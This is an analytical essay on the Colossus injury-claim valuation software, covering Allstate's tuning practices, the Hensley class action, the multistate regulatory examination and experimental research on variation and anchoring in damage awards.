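The screens for unusual payments could make things worse. Suppose twenty claims each have a recommendation of $10,000. Nineteen settle for $9,500, and a jury awards $20,000 on the twentieth. The payment rate is just over 1.00, so the curve stays where it is. But the award is more than four standard deviations from the median of this small group, so Exhibit D's first screen would remove it. The rate would then drop to 0.95 and the curve would come down. In practice, Allstate would measure the spread across all its claims nationwide, so a verdict of that size might survive the first screen, but it would still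 be flagged for review. Romano and Hunter call excluding verdicts controversial and argue for keeping them as the best evidence of what a claim is worth.

Exhibit D also requires head office to review how a region's staff evaluate claims if the region goes through two tuning periods in a row without any adjustment. That may be a good idea, because a payment rate that never moves could mean that adjusters are simply copying the software. But Exhibit D requires no similar review for a region where the curve has fallen five times in a row, which is the pattern a feedback loop would produce.

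By 2010, Allstate had tuned every region at least ten times. Ten resets at 95% would have cut the high figures to about 60% of their starting point, but the agreement doesn't record the payment rates from those years, so it can't establish whether this happened. Exhibit D governed only what Allstate did afterward. The agreement never applied to any other insurer, and it expired at the end of 2015.

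## The Allstate examination and the dispute over underpayment

James Basham hurt an already bad back in a car accident in 1997. According to Legal Newsline's *ANPAC group chose to fight rather than settle in Miller County, Ark*, Colossus recommended a settlement of $6,809 to $7,969, and Basham accepted $7,168.37 without negotiating. Years later he joined a class action accusing insurers of using the program to underpay people like him. Under questioning, he said $5,000 would have been fair.

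Whether Basham's insurer underpaid him depends on the baseline, which could be past settlements, likely trial value or a schedule. If the baseline is what the insurer paid before it had the software, any cut counts as underpayment, even if the insurer used to be generous. Trial value is the average award, counting lost cases as zero, and a claimant can reasonably accept less because trials cost money. If a lawyer takes a third of a $10,000 award, the client keeps $6,667 before other costs, which is less than Basham got. No schedule covered his claim.

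Basham received 90% of the top of the Colossus range, so his payment was roughly in line with his insurer's own curve. The case never went to trial, so its trial value is unknown. His answer suggests he was content with the money, but most people have little idea what juries award for a back injury.

The parties to the dispute use different baselines, often without saying so, though none used a schedule. Critics who cite insurers' "savings" from Colossus are comparing payments with earlier settlements. Romano and Hunter do this for most of their report, but they switch to trial value when they argue that jury verdicts are the best evidence of what a claim is worth. The class action also relied on trial value, since it accused insurers of paying less than policyholders could legally have recovered from the driver at fault. Insurers and regulators mostly compared payments with the insurer's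 own recent settlements.

### The critics' case

Romano had run the program's tuning at Allstate. Yerak reports in *Former Allstate claims manager offers insight into computerized auto injury payouts*, a 2013 Chicago Tribune profile, that Allstate gave Romano a performance award in 2007 and that he later sued the company over medical leave. He said the two sides settled for a nominal amount, and he denied that the lawsuit had motivated his criticism. He also told the newspaper he felt that some of what Allstate had directed him to do was improper and hurt claimants.

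*Low Ball* is an advocacy report written to persuade regulators to supervise claims software more closely. The allegation in its subtitle is only that "some insurers can manipulate" these systems. Its best evidence is in an appendix by Hunter, a former Texas insurance commissioner, who quotes company documents and testimony that an Arkansas court had released from confidentiality.

Allstate redesigned its claims handling in 1993 and 1994 and hired the consulting firm McKinsey for the work. Allstate's reason, according to the regulators' agreement reproduced by the Idaho Department of Insurance, was that its injury payments were rising faster than inflation, medical prices and the rest of the industry's payments. McKinsey's slides described the redesign as a "Zero Sum Economic Game" between Allstate and its policyholders, and one slide read, "Allstate gains, others must lose". According to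 Bonnett, the redesign also aimed to reduce the number of claimants who hired lawyers.

Romano and Hunter write that McKinsey played a central role in persuading Allstate to adopt Colossus, but the regulators found that Allstate had begun evaluating the program separately from the redesign. The difference matters less than it might seem, because the program's sellers promised much the same thing as McKinsey.

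Continuum, which then owned Colossus, projected that the software would save Allstate about $308 million, including $264 million on injury claims. A later CSC slide about what Colossus "Really" does listed "Lowers indemnity payouts" first. Another slide put average savings at 19.8%. CSC's director of Colossus services testified that the average had been about 19% or 19.8% for a number of customers at one point.

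Other insurers reported savings too, according to notes that an employee of Westfield Insurance took at a user meeting and in later calls. Erie's representative called the savings excellent, and Ohio Casualty put them at 30% when adjusters used the program correctly. Ohio Casualty required a manager's permission to depart from Colossus on many claims, while St. Paul left the decision to the adjuster. The notes are second-hand, and the speakers may have wanted to impress each other.

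The most damaging document is an undated memo in which Allstate told managers that it had set Colossus about 20% below what its regional offices had been paying on average. The memo added that adjusters could pay more, but that in most cases they would want to stay within the range or below it. Unlike the slides, which contain a seller's promises, the memo is Allstate's own account of what it had done.

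CSC grew wary of the word "savings" because senior managers at insurance companies disliked it, and a guide for its consultants suggested "consistency" or "benefit" instead. An internal email from 2005 expressed doubt that customers had spent millions on Colossus "just to get consistent".

The email had a point, because consistency alone doesn't save money. Suppose an insurer pays $8,000 on one claim and $12,000 on an identical one. It could pay $10,000 on each instead, but the total would still be $20,000. To save 19.8% and be consistent, it would have to pay $8,020 on each. The claimant who used to get $12,000 would lose almost $4,000, and the other would gain $20.

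An insurer could still defend a lower average by arguing that it used to overpay. Allstate's general counsel complained about lawyers who ran up medical bills to increase general damages. Bonnett quotes a 1999 report in which the Insurance Research Council found that more than a third of auto injury claims appeared to involve fraud or exaggeration. But a 20% cut to the whole curve reduces the payment for pain and suffering by the same percentage for someone with a real herniated disc as for someone who faked a sore neck.

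The 19.8% also may not have lasted. Insurance Services Office (ISO), which sold a rival program, wrote in a paper for potential customers that Colossus saved about 20% in pilots but that the savings usually fell to between 1% and 7%. ISO blamed adjusters, who learned which answers would produce the settlement figure they needed. It offered to prevent this by recording every assessment and alerting a supervisor if someone ran the same claim eight or ten times.

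Romano and Hunter treat ISO's paper as a rival's admission against its own interest, and so as credible evidence that Colossus cut payments. I don't find that convincing, because ISO was selling the same kind of product and needed customers to believe that such products saved money. ISO also had a reason to exaggerate how quickly its competitor's savings faded. If the paper is right, adjusters undid much of the cut by gaming the program.

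### Eight ways to lower an offer

Romano and Hunter list eight ways insurers can get lower figures out of Colossus. The last column of this table is an inference about where an outsider would have to look for evidence of each.

| Method | What the insurer does | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the whole curve | Sets every region's values a fixed percentage lower | Tuning records |
| Filter the tuning sample | Removes jury verdicts and other expensive claims | Tuning records |
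| Redraw the curve | Drags the line on the tuning graph to the desired level | Tuning records |
| Change the diagnosis | Has adjusters choose a milder injury code than the doctors' findings support | Medical file |
| Change the prognosis | Encourages adjusters to enter "resolved" for someone who needs more treatment | Medical file |
| Block some entries | Forbids adjusters to enter likely future treatment or impairment ratings | Staff instructions and medical file |
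| Shrink the bills | Enters medical bills after repricing software has reduced them | Original bills |
| Blame the claimant | Encourages adjusters to find the claimant partly at fault | Accident file |

The first three methods change the price of every similar injury in a region, and they leave a record that a regulator who knows what to look for can find. The other five mostly affect one claim at a time. Many of the individual decisions will look reasonable, and some will be, since some claimants are partly to blame and some medical reports overstate an injury. Finding a pattern requires comparing the entries with the underlying records on many claims.

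Romano and Hunter say that most criticism of Colossus has focused on tuning, while manipulated entries are harder to identify. They also describe how an insurer can combine the two, by lowering the curve when it installs the program and then controlling data entry and later tuning so that the savings last.

### The Hensley class action

The documents that Hunter quotes came from *Hensley v. Computer Sciences Corporation*. Georgia Hensley, a customer of Allstate's subsidiary Encompass, filed the case in Miller County, Arkansas, on February 7, 2005, just before a federal law moved most large class actions out of state courts. She and other plaintiffs accused more than 500 insurers, and the makers of Colossus and two similar programs, of conspiring to undervalue injury claims. They also alleged fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith.

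The case covered only first-party claims, made under uninsured and underinsured motorist policies. CSC's lawyers still put the proposed class at more than one million people, according to Jones Day's *Computer Sciences Corporation achieves settlement in computer software class action* (2010).

Hartford was one of the early defendants to settle. Korris (2007), in *Hartford Insurance puts up $26 million to settle 'Colosuss' class action*, reported that Hartford agreed to compensate class members, stop using Colossus and pay up to $26 million in legal fees and costs. Other defendants objected that notice of the settlement would encourage their customers to switch to Hartford.

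Reports differ on the total cost of the settlements. In mid-2007, Southeast Texas Record's *'Colossus' class action costing defendants more than $293 million* listed ten approved or proposed settlements. Later that year, the Record's *Discovery battle leads many Colossus defendants to settlements* put the total for the same ten at more than $347 million. Adding up the individual amounts explains the difference.

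| Settlement | Relief for claimants | Lawyers' fees and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hartford | $215 million | $26 million |
| American Family | $52 million | $27 million |
| Eight others | about $15 million | about $12 million |
| Total | about $282 million | about $65 million |

The total is about $347 million, or about $294 million without Hartford's and American Family's $53 million in legal fees. The lower headline figure therefore seems to leave out the two largest fee awards.

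Romano and Hunter write that class members received over $400 million, which is plausible for the whole litigation. More insurers settled after 2007. Allstate isn't among the ten settlements, but by March 2009 Westfield was the only insurer left in the main case. *Preliminary Approval in Action Against Computer Sciences* (2009), by Nix Patterson, one of the law firms for the class, refers to claimants from 24 insurance groups.

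Class members may not have received that much themselves. In mid-2008, Southeast Texas Record's *Colossal class action hits Texarkana* put the settlements at nearly $300 million and the lawyers' fees at $73 million. CSC's settlement in 2009 added $28 million in fees and costs. If the fees were on top of the $300 million, the total was about $401 million, and a quarter of it went to lawyers. The consumer group may have counted the lawyers' share as payments to the class.

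The settlements are weak evidence of underpayment, whatever the total, because no court ever decided whether the insurers had underpaid anyone. The insurers say they settled because fighting cost more. The plaintiffs asked for every injury claim file since 1996, and by mid-2008 the judge had left more than 60 motions undecided. Without rulings, the insurers had nothing to appeal. One of them, 21st Century Insurance, described a similar experience to the US Supreme Court in its *Brief of 21st Century Casualty Company*. It had joined the litigation late, in a spin-off case where Basham was the only remaining plaintiff, and his lawyers waited months to tell the court and the defendants that he had died. The brief is one-sided, but its complaint about costs is believable.

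Westfield, the last insurer in the main case, defended itself on the merits. According to Southeast Texas Record's *CSC settles out of Colossus class action*, Westfield said that it had used past settlements as a guide rather than a savings target, and had a history of paying 40% more than Colossus's benchmarks. If so, the program wasn't capping Westfield's payments, but its curve was far too low by the standard of its own settlements. Under the rules that Allstate later accepted, a payment rate of 1.40 would have called for a higher curve.

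### What the regulators did

State regulators were already worried about Allstate's secrecy. A Missouri judge had fined the company more than $7 million for refusing to hand over records about how it evaluated claims, according to Insurance Journal's *Allstate Settles In Missouri Disputed Records Case* (2008). Florida threatened to stop it from writing new car insurance. In 2008 Allstate released the McKinsey documents and posted 150,000 records online.

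On March 30, 2009, Illinois opened an examination on behalf of itself, Florida, Iowa and New York. The regulators planned three phases:

1. Review Allstate's injury claim practices since the mid-1990s, including the McKinsey redesign and Colossus.
2. Analyze electronic data on its injury claims.
3. Review individual claim files, if the regulators thought it necessary.

A contractor did much of the work, going through more than a million pages of documents and interviewing over forty current and former claims employees. Allstate supplied data on nearly two million claims. After more than 8,500 hours of work, the four states decided they didn't need to look at individual files and skipped the third phase.

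The regulators "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims". They found that Allstate used Colossus on about half of its auto injury claims and settled more than 90% of those within the Evaluation Range. They found no rule requiring staff to settle near the Colossus figure.

They were less satisfied with the tuning. The agreement calls for closer management oversight of which claims Allstate used and how many it used in each region, but it reports "no evidence of improprieties" in any particular tuning. New York's deputy superintendent, Steven Nachman, was more critical in interviews. He told Hemenway, writing for National Underwriter, that Allstate's use of the program had not always accounted for regional differences or reflected recent settlements. According to a magazine article published by CLM, an association for claims professionals, he also said regional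 managers had too much freedom to retune the program and some had left out important data such as jury verdicts.

Leaving out verdicts, one of the eight methods in the table, has the same effect on the next claimant whether a manager does it carelessly or deliberately. The agreement doesn't accuse anyone of doing it on purpose.

Allstate admitted no wrongdoing and put $10 million into a fund to train regulators to examine claims software. None of it went to claimants. Each of the four lead states received $50,000 for expenses, and the participating states shared the remaining $9.8 million according to how much car insurance Allstate sold there. Hemenway counted 41 states besides the four leaders, or 45 in all, while Romano and Hunter give a total of 47. In exchange, the participating regulators gave up enforcement action over matters the agreement covered, though they could still pursue individual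 complaints.

### What the examination could and could not detect

The examination covered two million claims in 8,500 hours, or about 15 seconds per claim, and those hours also included the work on documents and interviews. The short time per claim isn't a fault in itself, because a computer can analyze two million records as easily as two thousand. The value of the analysis depends on what the records contained.

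The regulators had good enough data to compare payments with Allstate's own valuations, which is how they arrived at the 90% figure. Allstate's consultant set the Evaluation Range and adjusters were supposed to negotiate within it, so a high percentage shows that staff followed the procedure. The figure could still have been over 90% if every range had been 20% too low.

The data were badly suited to showing whether Allstate cut settlements when it installed Colossus. They covered claims from 1995 to mid-2009 on which Allstate had used the program, plus every injury claim it paid and closed in 2008, so they included no settlements from before the program for comparison. The 2008 claims did allow a comparison between claims with and without Colossus, but Allstate presumably didn't choose at random which claims to run through the program, and the injuries in the two groups may have been quite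 different.

The examiners could instead have learned about an initial cut from documents, since they had Allstate's papers on testing and tuning the program and documents from *Hensley*. Perhaps they saw the memo about the 20% and concluded that Allstate had been overpaying before. Perhaps they only checked whether the curve matched recent settlements, in which case an old cut wouldn't have counted. The agreement doesn't give their reasoning and keeps the examination materials confidential.

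The examination's largest gap was data entry. A database can contain a code for a neck strain, but only the medical file can show that two doctors diagnosed a herniated disc. The examiners could have looked for suspicious patterns, such as an office that found almost every claimant 10% to blame, but they could not have told whether a particular entry was right. The agreement reflects this limit and makes no finding about the payment of any individual claim.

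A random sample of 400 files would have been large enough for a useful review, with a margin of error of about five percentage points on a yes-or-no question such as whether the injury code matched the diagnosis. Independent adjusters could have recoded those files without seeing the original entries. If the new codes had produced higher recommendations much more often than lower ones, that would have been strong evidence of manipulation. A roughly even split would have made the critics' argument about data entry much weaker.

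The regulators had no measure of trial value either. Allstate must have had some claims that went to a verdict after Colossus valued them, and the regulators could have started by comparing the two figures. But such cases are unusual, as the Washington DC verdicts were, so the gap would probably exaggerate how low ordinary offers were.

The finding is therefore best read as meaning that the examiners did not see a company-wide problem in what they examined. Robert Hartwig, president of the Insurance Information Institute, similarly said the examination found no convincing evidence that Allstate was systematically making low offers. Allstate said it was pleased with the result.

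The Consumer Federation of America's *Some Auto Insurers May Be Underpaying Bodily Injury Claims* argued that Allstate's new rules for tuning its software were obviously meant to fix problems that the regulators claimed not to have found. Romano and Hunter later complained that nobody had interviewed Romano. They also pointed out that the ban on rewarding adjusters for low settlements didn't cover the adjusters' managers, many of whom could earn bonuses.

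Still, the consumer group conceded that Allstate might have improved its use of Colossus before the examination began. It also said that, because Allstate had to reform how it tuned the program, the high end of its range "may be satisfactory in most cases". This narrows the disagreement. The critics' strongest evidence concerns the 1990s, when Allstate installed Colossus, while the regulators' new rules concern the years after 2010.

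### The good-faith defence

Bonnett offers the most detailed legal defence of Colossus. US states use different tests for bad faith. Under some, an insurer acts in bad faith if it was careless. Under others, it does so if it had no reasonable justification for its decision, and under the strictest, only if it knew it was acting unreasonably or didn't care. Bonnett argues that an insurer using Colossus should pass all of these tests, because the program makes adjusters go through the medical records, as a reasonable investigation would, and keeps out their personal feelings. An adjuster who has had knee surgery, for example, might otherwise be more generous to a claimant with a knee injury.

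Some court decisions support this. In *Benyo v. Allstate*, a 1998 California case, the court found that the adjuster had used Colossus without relying on it exclusively, and it treated this as good-faith claims handling. But courts judge bad faith by how the insurer behaved, and an insurer can behave reasonably and still offer too little.

An insurer can pay less than a claim's trial value without acting in bad faith. In *Morland v. Allstate*, an Ohio case from 2000, Allstate refused to pay Morland anything under his underinsured motorist coverage because it doubted that the accident had caused his carpal tunnel syndrome. A jury awarded him the policy limit, so Allstate had underpaid him by that whole amount, measured against trial value. The court still rejected his bad-faith claim because the cause of the injury was "fairly debatable".

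Bonnett also argues that the fear of lawsuits stops insurers from manipulating the program, citing a study in which average punitive awards in bad-faith cases ranged from $6.8 million to $10.6 million. Such awards might deter an insurer from cheating its own policyholders, but they do much less to protect third-party claimants, most of whom cannot bring a bad-faith case. Small shortfalls are also unlikely to reach court, because if an insurer underpays a policyholder by $1,500, a lawyer working for a third of the recovery would earn $500.

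The note reports that insurers value claims correctly about 70% of the time, based on *Benyo*, and that a lawyer's own firm put the figure at 90%. Neither figure comes with a definition of "correctly" or shows whether the errors were mostly too high or too low. If most of the other 30% of valuations were too low, the 70% figure would be consistent with the critics' case.

The defence is strongest on variation between adjusters. A program that makes every adjuster answer the same questions probably reduces it, and the regulators agreed that such software can bring "increased objectivity and efficiency". But this doesn't address the complaint about the curve, because an insurer could investigate every claim carefully, treat every claimant alike and still cut every valuation by 20%.

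### Did payments actually fall?

Company totals are a poor way to settle the dispute. In *The "Good Hands" Company*, a 2007 Consumer Federation of America report, Hunter argued that Allstate was paying out a shrinking share of its premiums in benefits while its profits grew. Underpaying claims would shrink that share, but so would higher prices or fewer accidents among Allstate's customers.

Insurers can point out that the average injury payment has gone up. Romano and Hunter predicted this reply and warned that rising medical bills could hide a fall in payments for pain and suffering. For example, if a typical payment went from $5,000 for bills and $5,000 for pain to $8,000 for bills and $4,000 for pain, the total would rise by 20% while the amount for pain fell by 20%. They advised regulators to track medical bills and pain payments separately.

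The closest public figure is the Insurance Research Council's ratio of total payment to medical bills, which rose between 2018 and 2022. In the example above, the ratio would have fallen from $2.00 to $1.50. So the industry as a whole doesn't seem to have been holding down payments for pain and suffering in those years. But the ratio covers both insurers that used Colossus and insurers that didn't, and these figures start more than twenty years after Allstate set its first curve.

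## Experiments on how much awards for the same injury vary

How much Colossus can gain by making adjusters more consistent depends on how far apart they are without it, and on why they differ.

Some differences between awards are justified. A year of pain should bring more than a month of it, and a leg may be worth more to a dancer than to a violinist, to adapt an example from Diamond, Saks and Landsman (1998), in *Juror Judgments about Liability and Damages*. Other differences depend only on who decided the case. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) gives the example of two judges in one courthouse who give different sentences for the same crime. Sunstein, in *The Outrage Heuristic*, defines noise as "unjustified variability in judgments". This definition is hard to apply to real awards because somebody must first decide which differences between victims should count.

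Giving many people an identical file avoids the problem, since any difference in their answers must come from them and not from the victim. A convenient measure for two judgments is the relative difference:

*relative difference = gap between the two judgments ÷ average of the two*

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* describes a 2015 study in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman showed a series of cases to 48 underwriters, who set policy prices, at a large insurer. One underwriter might ask $9,500 a year for a risk that another priced at $16,700. The relative difference is 55%, which is the $7,200 gap divided by the $13,100 average. To score a whole group, researchers can take the median of this figure across all pairs of people. Kahneman and his co-authors call this exercise a noise audit, and it can be run without knowing the right answer.

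Studies of jurors usually report the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) as a percentage of the average. For judgments that follow a bell curve, this percentage is close to the median relative difference. For example, a median relative difference of 43% goes with a standard deviation of about 45%.

### Claims staff with the same file

According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?*, two of the people who wrote *Noise* audited an insurance company and found a median difference of 43% between its claims adjusters and 55% between its underwriters on identical claims. They also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected among experts, and the median answer was 10%.

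If two adjusters' payments for the same claim average $10,000, a 10% difference means one pays $9,500 and the other $10,500. A 43% difference means they pay $7,850 and $12,150, and half of all pairs of adjusters differ by more than that.

In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman gave a higher figure for people who assess claims, "like 58 percent". The 43% is probably the better figure, because it was published later, in the book, and he seems to have been speaking from memory.

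Neither number measures the variation in awards for pain alone, which may well be larger. Suppose each $10,000 payment includes $5,000 of medical bills and every adjuster agrees on the bills. The $4,300 gap then comes entirely from the pain component, which averages $5,000, so the relative difference for pain alone is 86%. Adjusters don't agree perfectly about bills, so the real figure would be lower. The audit also covered only one company, and another insurer's staff might have had better training or stricter supervisors.

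Kahneman argues that underwriters' high and low prices don't balance out, because the company has made two mistakes. The case for balancing out is even weaker for claims. The insurer's total may come out right, but the person who got $7,850 doesn't share in the other claimant's $12,150.

### What court records can show

Courts don't hear the same case repeatedly, so researchers who study real awards group them by injury and look at how much they vary within each group. In 1989 Randall Bovbjerg, Frank Sloan and James Blumstein did this with jury verdicts from Florida and Kansas City, using a nine-point scale of severity. Their article argued for using a schedule to set awards for pain and suffering. Avraham still considered it relevant in *Putting a Price on Pain and Suffering* (2006), published in the same law review.

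Juries tend to award more for worse injuries. But Diamond and colleagues point out that a nine-point severity scale can't distinguish deafness from the loss of a kidney if both are at the same level. A jury may have good reason to award different amounts for the two, but a researcher using only the scale will count the difference as unexplained. Insurers' settlements also follow a pattern. When Kip Viscusi examined more than 10,000 closed product liability claims in the 1980s, payments for non-economic harm varied systematically with the economic losses and the type of injury.

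The most detailed breakdown comes from Taiwan, where judges decide these cases without juries. In *Pain and Suffering Damages in Personal Injury Cases*, Chang, Eisenberg and colleagues (2017) coded 323 district court awards made between 2008 and 2012. They included every medical malpractice case they could find in which the plaintiff won pain and suffering damages, and a one-in-ten sample of more than 3,000 car accident cases. They excluded cases in which the victim died or was in a persistent vegetative state. The median award for pain was $6,667.

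Taiwanese judges work with almost as little guidance as Californian jurors. The Supreme Court of Taiwan has told them to consider factors such as the parties' education, assets and income, the victim's pain and the defendant's repentance, and judges tend to copy this list into their decisions before stating the award. The most common pain awards were round sums such as 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 Taiwan dollars, whereas only 17 of the awards for medical expenses ended in two or more zeroes. This suggests that judges pick a rough size for the pain award instead of adding up separate parts.

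The awards were still fairly predictable. The main statistical model accounted for 58% of the variation in awards, measured on a logarithmic scale, and most of that came from medical expenses and the seriousness of the injury. The victim's income and damage to property made no detectable difference. Chang and colleagues also found no significant difference between court districts in the ratio of damages for pain and suffering to other damages.

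In Taiwan, claimants with twice the medical expenses received only about 20% more for pain and suffering, whereas the multiplier method would have doubled the amount. Chang and colleagues report that claimants with serious injuries received 52% to 65% more than those with minor ones, but they read these percentages directly off a logarithmic model. Converted correctly, even the lowest figure becomes about 68%.

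Some of the remaining 42% must come from facts that the researchers couldn't code, such as how badly a particular person slept, so it isn't all noise. Some of the 58% is unjustified. Plaintiffs who were more to blame for the accident got more for their pain, perhaps because judges set a higher figure when they knew they would be deducting a share for blame. Defendants with lawyers also faced higher awards, perhaps because people hire lawyers when a lot of money is at stake. A model can use both patterns to predict awards, but neither helps a judge decide what the pain was worth.

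The variation that the model leaves unexplained can be roughly compared with the noise audit's results. If the logarithms of Taiwanese awards follow a bell curve, as they more or less do, two awards with the same predicted value would have a median relative difference of between 50% and 65%, which is larger than the adjusters' 43%. But the Taiwanese cases may differ in ways the model doesn't capture, whereas the adjusters all assessed the same file.

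### One trial, 1,042 jurors

Diamond and colleagues removed that doubt by showing one trial to 1,042 mock jurors, adults from Cook County, Illinois, who were eligible for jury service and received $100 each. They combined transcripts of several asbestos cases into a fictional one, *Boyd v. American Beryllium Corporation*, and hired actors to perform it in a video of about two and a half hours. Thomas Boyd, a plasterer, blamed his lung disease on a fireproofing spray, and the company blamed his smoking. Some jurors saw stronger evidence against the company, and some saw the evidence for punitive damages separately, but the facts about Boyd's losses were the same for everyone.

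Each juror first decided alone, and 51% found the company liable. The table gives the awards of jurors who favored Boyd, after the researchers lowered the highest 3% of awards to limit their effect.

| | Economic damages | Pain and suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $336,000 | $100,000 |
| Average | $355,320 | $223,807 |
| Standard deviation | $266,544 | $344,566 |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average | 75% | 154% |

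The jurors' awards for pain varied twice as much as their awards for economic losses. For economic losses, they had heard evidence of $18,500 in past medical costs, about $4,000 a year in future medical costs over a life expectancy of 16 years, and $300,000 in lost wages. The total, $382,500, was also the median economic award of the juries that went on to decide the case together. For pain, their only guide was the usual instruction to award a reasonable sum.

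Diamond and colleagues measured 21 things about each juror, including age, race, income, politics and opinions about lawsuits and big business. These helped a little in predicting who would find the company liable, but almost none of them was related to the size of the award. The only consistent predictor of award size was how much the juror had earlier said was fair compensation for other injuries, such as the loss of sight or facial scarring in a car accident, and even that relationship was weak. So a small part of the variation in awards seems to come from some people being consistently more generous than others, and a single price curve like Colossus's ought to remove that part best.

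Real jurors deliberate, and pooling their views should make awards vary less. The researchers sent 720 of the jurors to deliberate in 120 groups of six, and 24 of those juries gave separate awards for economic losses and pain. If a jury averaged six independent opinions, the standard deviation would shrink by a factor of the square root of six, or about 2.4. The last two rows of the next table apply that rule to juries of six and twelve.

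| Standard deviation as a share of the average | Economic damages | Pain and suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors before deliberating | 84% | 179% |
| Juries of six, actual | 78% | 147% |
| Juries of six, if they averaged | 34% | 73% |
| Juries of twelve, if they averaged | 24% | 52% |

The juries did not come close to averaging their members' views. Deliberation also pushed awards up. The average award for pain was $291,660 among individual jurors and $486,097 among juries, two thirds higher. There were only 24 juries, so a couple of very large awards could account for much of the difference.

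Diamond and colleagues want to bring back the traditional jury of twelve, which the US Supreme Court stopped requiring in the 1970s, but they didn't test one. Their results make the benefit doubtful for pain and suffering, since if six jurors don't average out their differences, twelve may not either. They suspect that jurors pool their estimates poorly because they have no reference points for pain. In a separate experiment by Diamond and Jonathan Casper, on damages in an antitrust case, deliberation worked better, cutting the spread from 82% of the average to 45%.

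### The first number mentioned

The sum the plaintiff's lawyer asks for is often the only reference point a jury hears. It can act as an anchor, a number mentioned before a judgment that pulls the judgment towards it, and lawyers have long suspected that asking for more gets more. In an experiment by James Zuehl, which Diamond and colleagues summarize, 39 mock juries considered the same injury. Juries that heard a request for $10,000 awarded $18,000 on average, those that heard $75,000 awarded $62,800, and those that heard $150,000 awarded $101,400.

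A request can also lower awards. In the Boyd trial, a quarter of the jurors heard the plaintiff ask for $250,000 for pain and the rest heard no figure. The median award was $100,000 in both groups, but 5% of the jurors who heard no figure awarded more than $1 million, while none who heard the request did. With awards trimmed at $1 million, the average was $149,345 among jurors who heard the request, about a third lower than the $225,674 among those who didn't.

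Campbell, Chao and colleagues (2016), in *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor*, tested whether an outlandish demand would damage a plaintiff's credibility and lose the case. They showed mock jurors a shortened medical malpractice trial in which the plaintiff asked for either $250,000 or $5 million for non-economic harm, then used a computer simulation to combine individual decisions into jury verdicts. The larger demand made jurors slightly less likely to find the defendant liable, but it greatly increased the damages awarded.

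The defence lawyer in the experiment either ignored the demand, attacked it as outrageous, or suggested $50,000 as the most the jury should award. Many defence lawyers avoid naming a figure because they fear it will sound like an admission, but Campbell and colleagues found that naming one did not hurt the defendant on liability. In *Anchors Away*, a seminar paper for defence lawyers, Magnus (2026) reports that naming a figure cut the award by 43% compared with ignoring damages, and by 76% compared with attacking the demand. Those percentages imply that attacking the demand more than doubled the award compared with ignoring it, a surprising result to accept from a summary. Magnus also lists one earlier experiment in which a defence figure reduced the award and another in which it had no effect.

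Judges may be open to the same influence. In the Taiwanese data, plaintiffs who asked for more were awarded more, even after Chang and colleagues adjusted for medical bills and the seriousness of the injury. They estimated the request and the award together, in two equations, because the same injury affects both. A companion study of fatal car accidents, *Pain and Suffering Damages in Wrongful Death Cases* (Chang, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2024), also links the amount requested to the award.

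This evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment, as Chang and colleagues admit. A plaintiff who asks for more may really be in more pain, in ways that a court file doesn't record, and Taiwanese judges can't award more than the plaintiff requests. Taiwan also charges a filing fee of around 1% of the claim, and plaintiffs who win only part of what they asked for pay the share of the fee that matches the share they lost. This only slightly discourages inflated requests, because asking for an extra $10,000 costs at most about $100. Lawyers seem to know this, since plaintiffs with a lawyer asked for more. Having a lawyer had no further effect on the award.

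Colossus has an advantage here because the claimant's demand isn't among the entries that determine its figure. A person who asks for $2,000 gets the same recommendation as one whose lawyer asks for $20,000, though what the insurer finally pays may still differ. But the recommendation can itself act as an anchor, because the adjuster sees it before negotiating, and Diamond and colleagues cite evidence that anchors influence both experts and novices. An insurer that sets its curve 20% low also gives every adjuster an anchor that is 20% low.

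### Giving people something to go on

Telling people what others have awarded may be the easiest way to make awards vary less. Wissler and Saks (2000), in *Instructing Jurors on General Damages in Personal Injury Cases*, reviewed the instructions that American judges read to jurors and mainly noted how little guidance they contain.

Legislatures have mostly responded with caps on damages. Chang and colleagues count 31 US states that limit non-economic or total damages in medical malpractice cases, and California's 1975 law set the limit at $250,000. A cap doesn't reduce variation below the limit, where most awards for ordinary injuries fall. If jurors hear about the cap, it could act as an anchor and raise awards for minor injuries.

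In a 1997 experiment, Michael Saks and colleagues gave some mock jurors no guidance and told others the maximum they could award. The rest learned about awards for similar injuries in one of four forms: the average, the range containing 80% of awards, both, or four example awards. Several of these forms reduced unwanted variation more than the cap did. Diamond and colleagues describe the reduction from showing jurors the distribution of past awards as substantial.

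It is hard to decide which past cases are similar. For a broken right arm, Diamond and colleagues ask whether the comparison should include every broken right arm, only those of people over sixty-five, or only those of right-handed people. A narrow group contains few cases, and a broad one hides differences that should matter. They suggest letting each side's lawyers present comparable awards, as owners do with neighboring properties when they appeal a property tax bill, while the judge excludes unrepresentative ones. New York judges already make a similar comparison after the verdict. Under a 1986 statute, a judge can find an award excessive or inadequate if it "deviates materially" from reasonable compensation. In a 1997 keyboard-injury case, *Geressy v. Digital Equipment Corp.*, Judge Weinstein checked the jury's figure against a list of comparable awards that the parties had supplied.

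Adjusters could work the same way, but someone would need to check the choice of comparisons. In court, the other side can object to a misleading example, but an insurer tuning Colossus chooses the comparisons itself, and the claimant has no chance to object if it leaves out large verdicts.

### From varying awards to fairer software

People do vary a great deal, so it is tempting to conclude that a consistent program would treat claimants more fairly. Statisticians split the average squared error of a set of judgments into two parts:

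*average squared error = bias² + noise²*

Bias is how far the average judgment is from the right one, and noise is the standard deviation around that average. Suppose the right payment on a claim is $10,000 and an insurer's adjusters get it right on average, with a standard deviation of $4,500, which corresponds to the audit's 43%. The table compares their payments with those of an insurer that always pays the $8,000 its program recommends, a cut of the size that Allstate's memo described. The third row shows the average of four adjusters' independent estimates, which has half the noise.

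| Who decides | Average payment | Typical error | Chance of less than $8,000 | One claimant in ten gets less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adjuster | $10,000 | $4,500 | 33% | $4,200 |
| Program set 20% low | $8,000 | $2,000 | 0% | $8,000 |
| Four adjusters, averaged | $10,000 | $2,250 | 19% | $7,100 |

By the usual statistical measure, the low program's error is less than half the single adjuster's, and it would still be smaller if the insurer cut payments by 40%. The measure counts overpaying and underpaying by a dollar as equally bad, so it doesn't show that all of the program's errors favor the insurer. Over a thousand such claims, the insurer would save $2 million.

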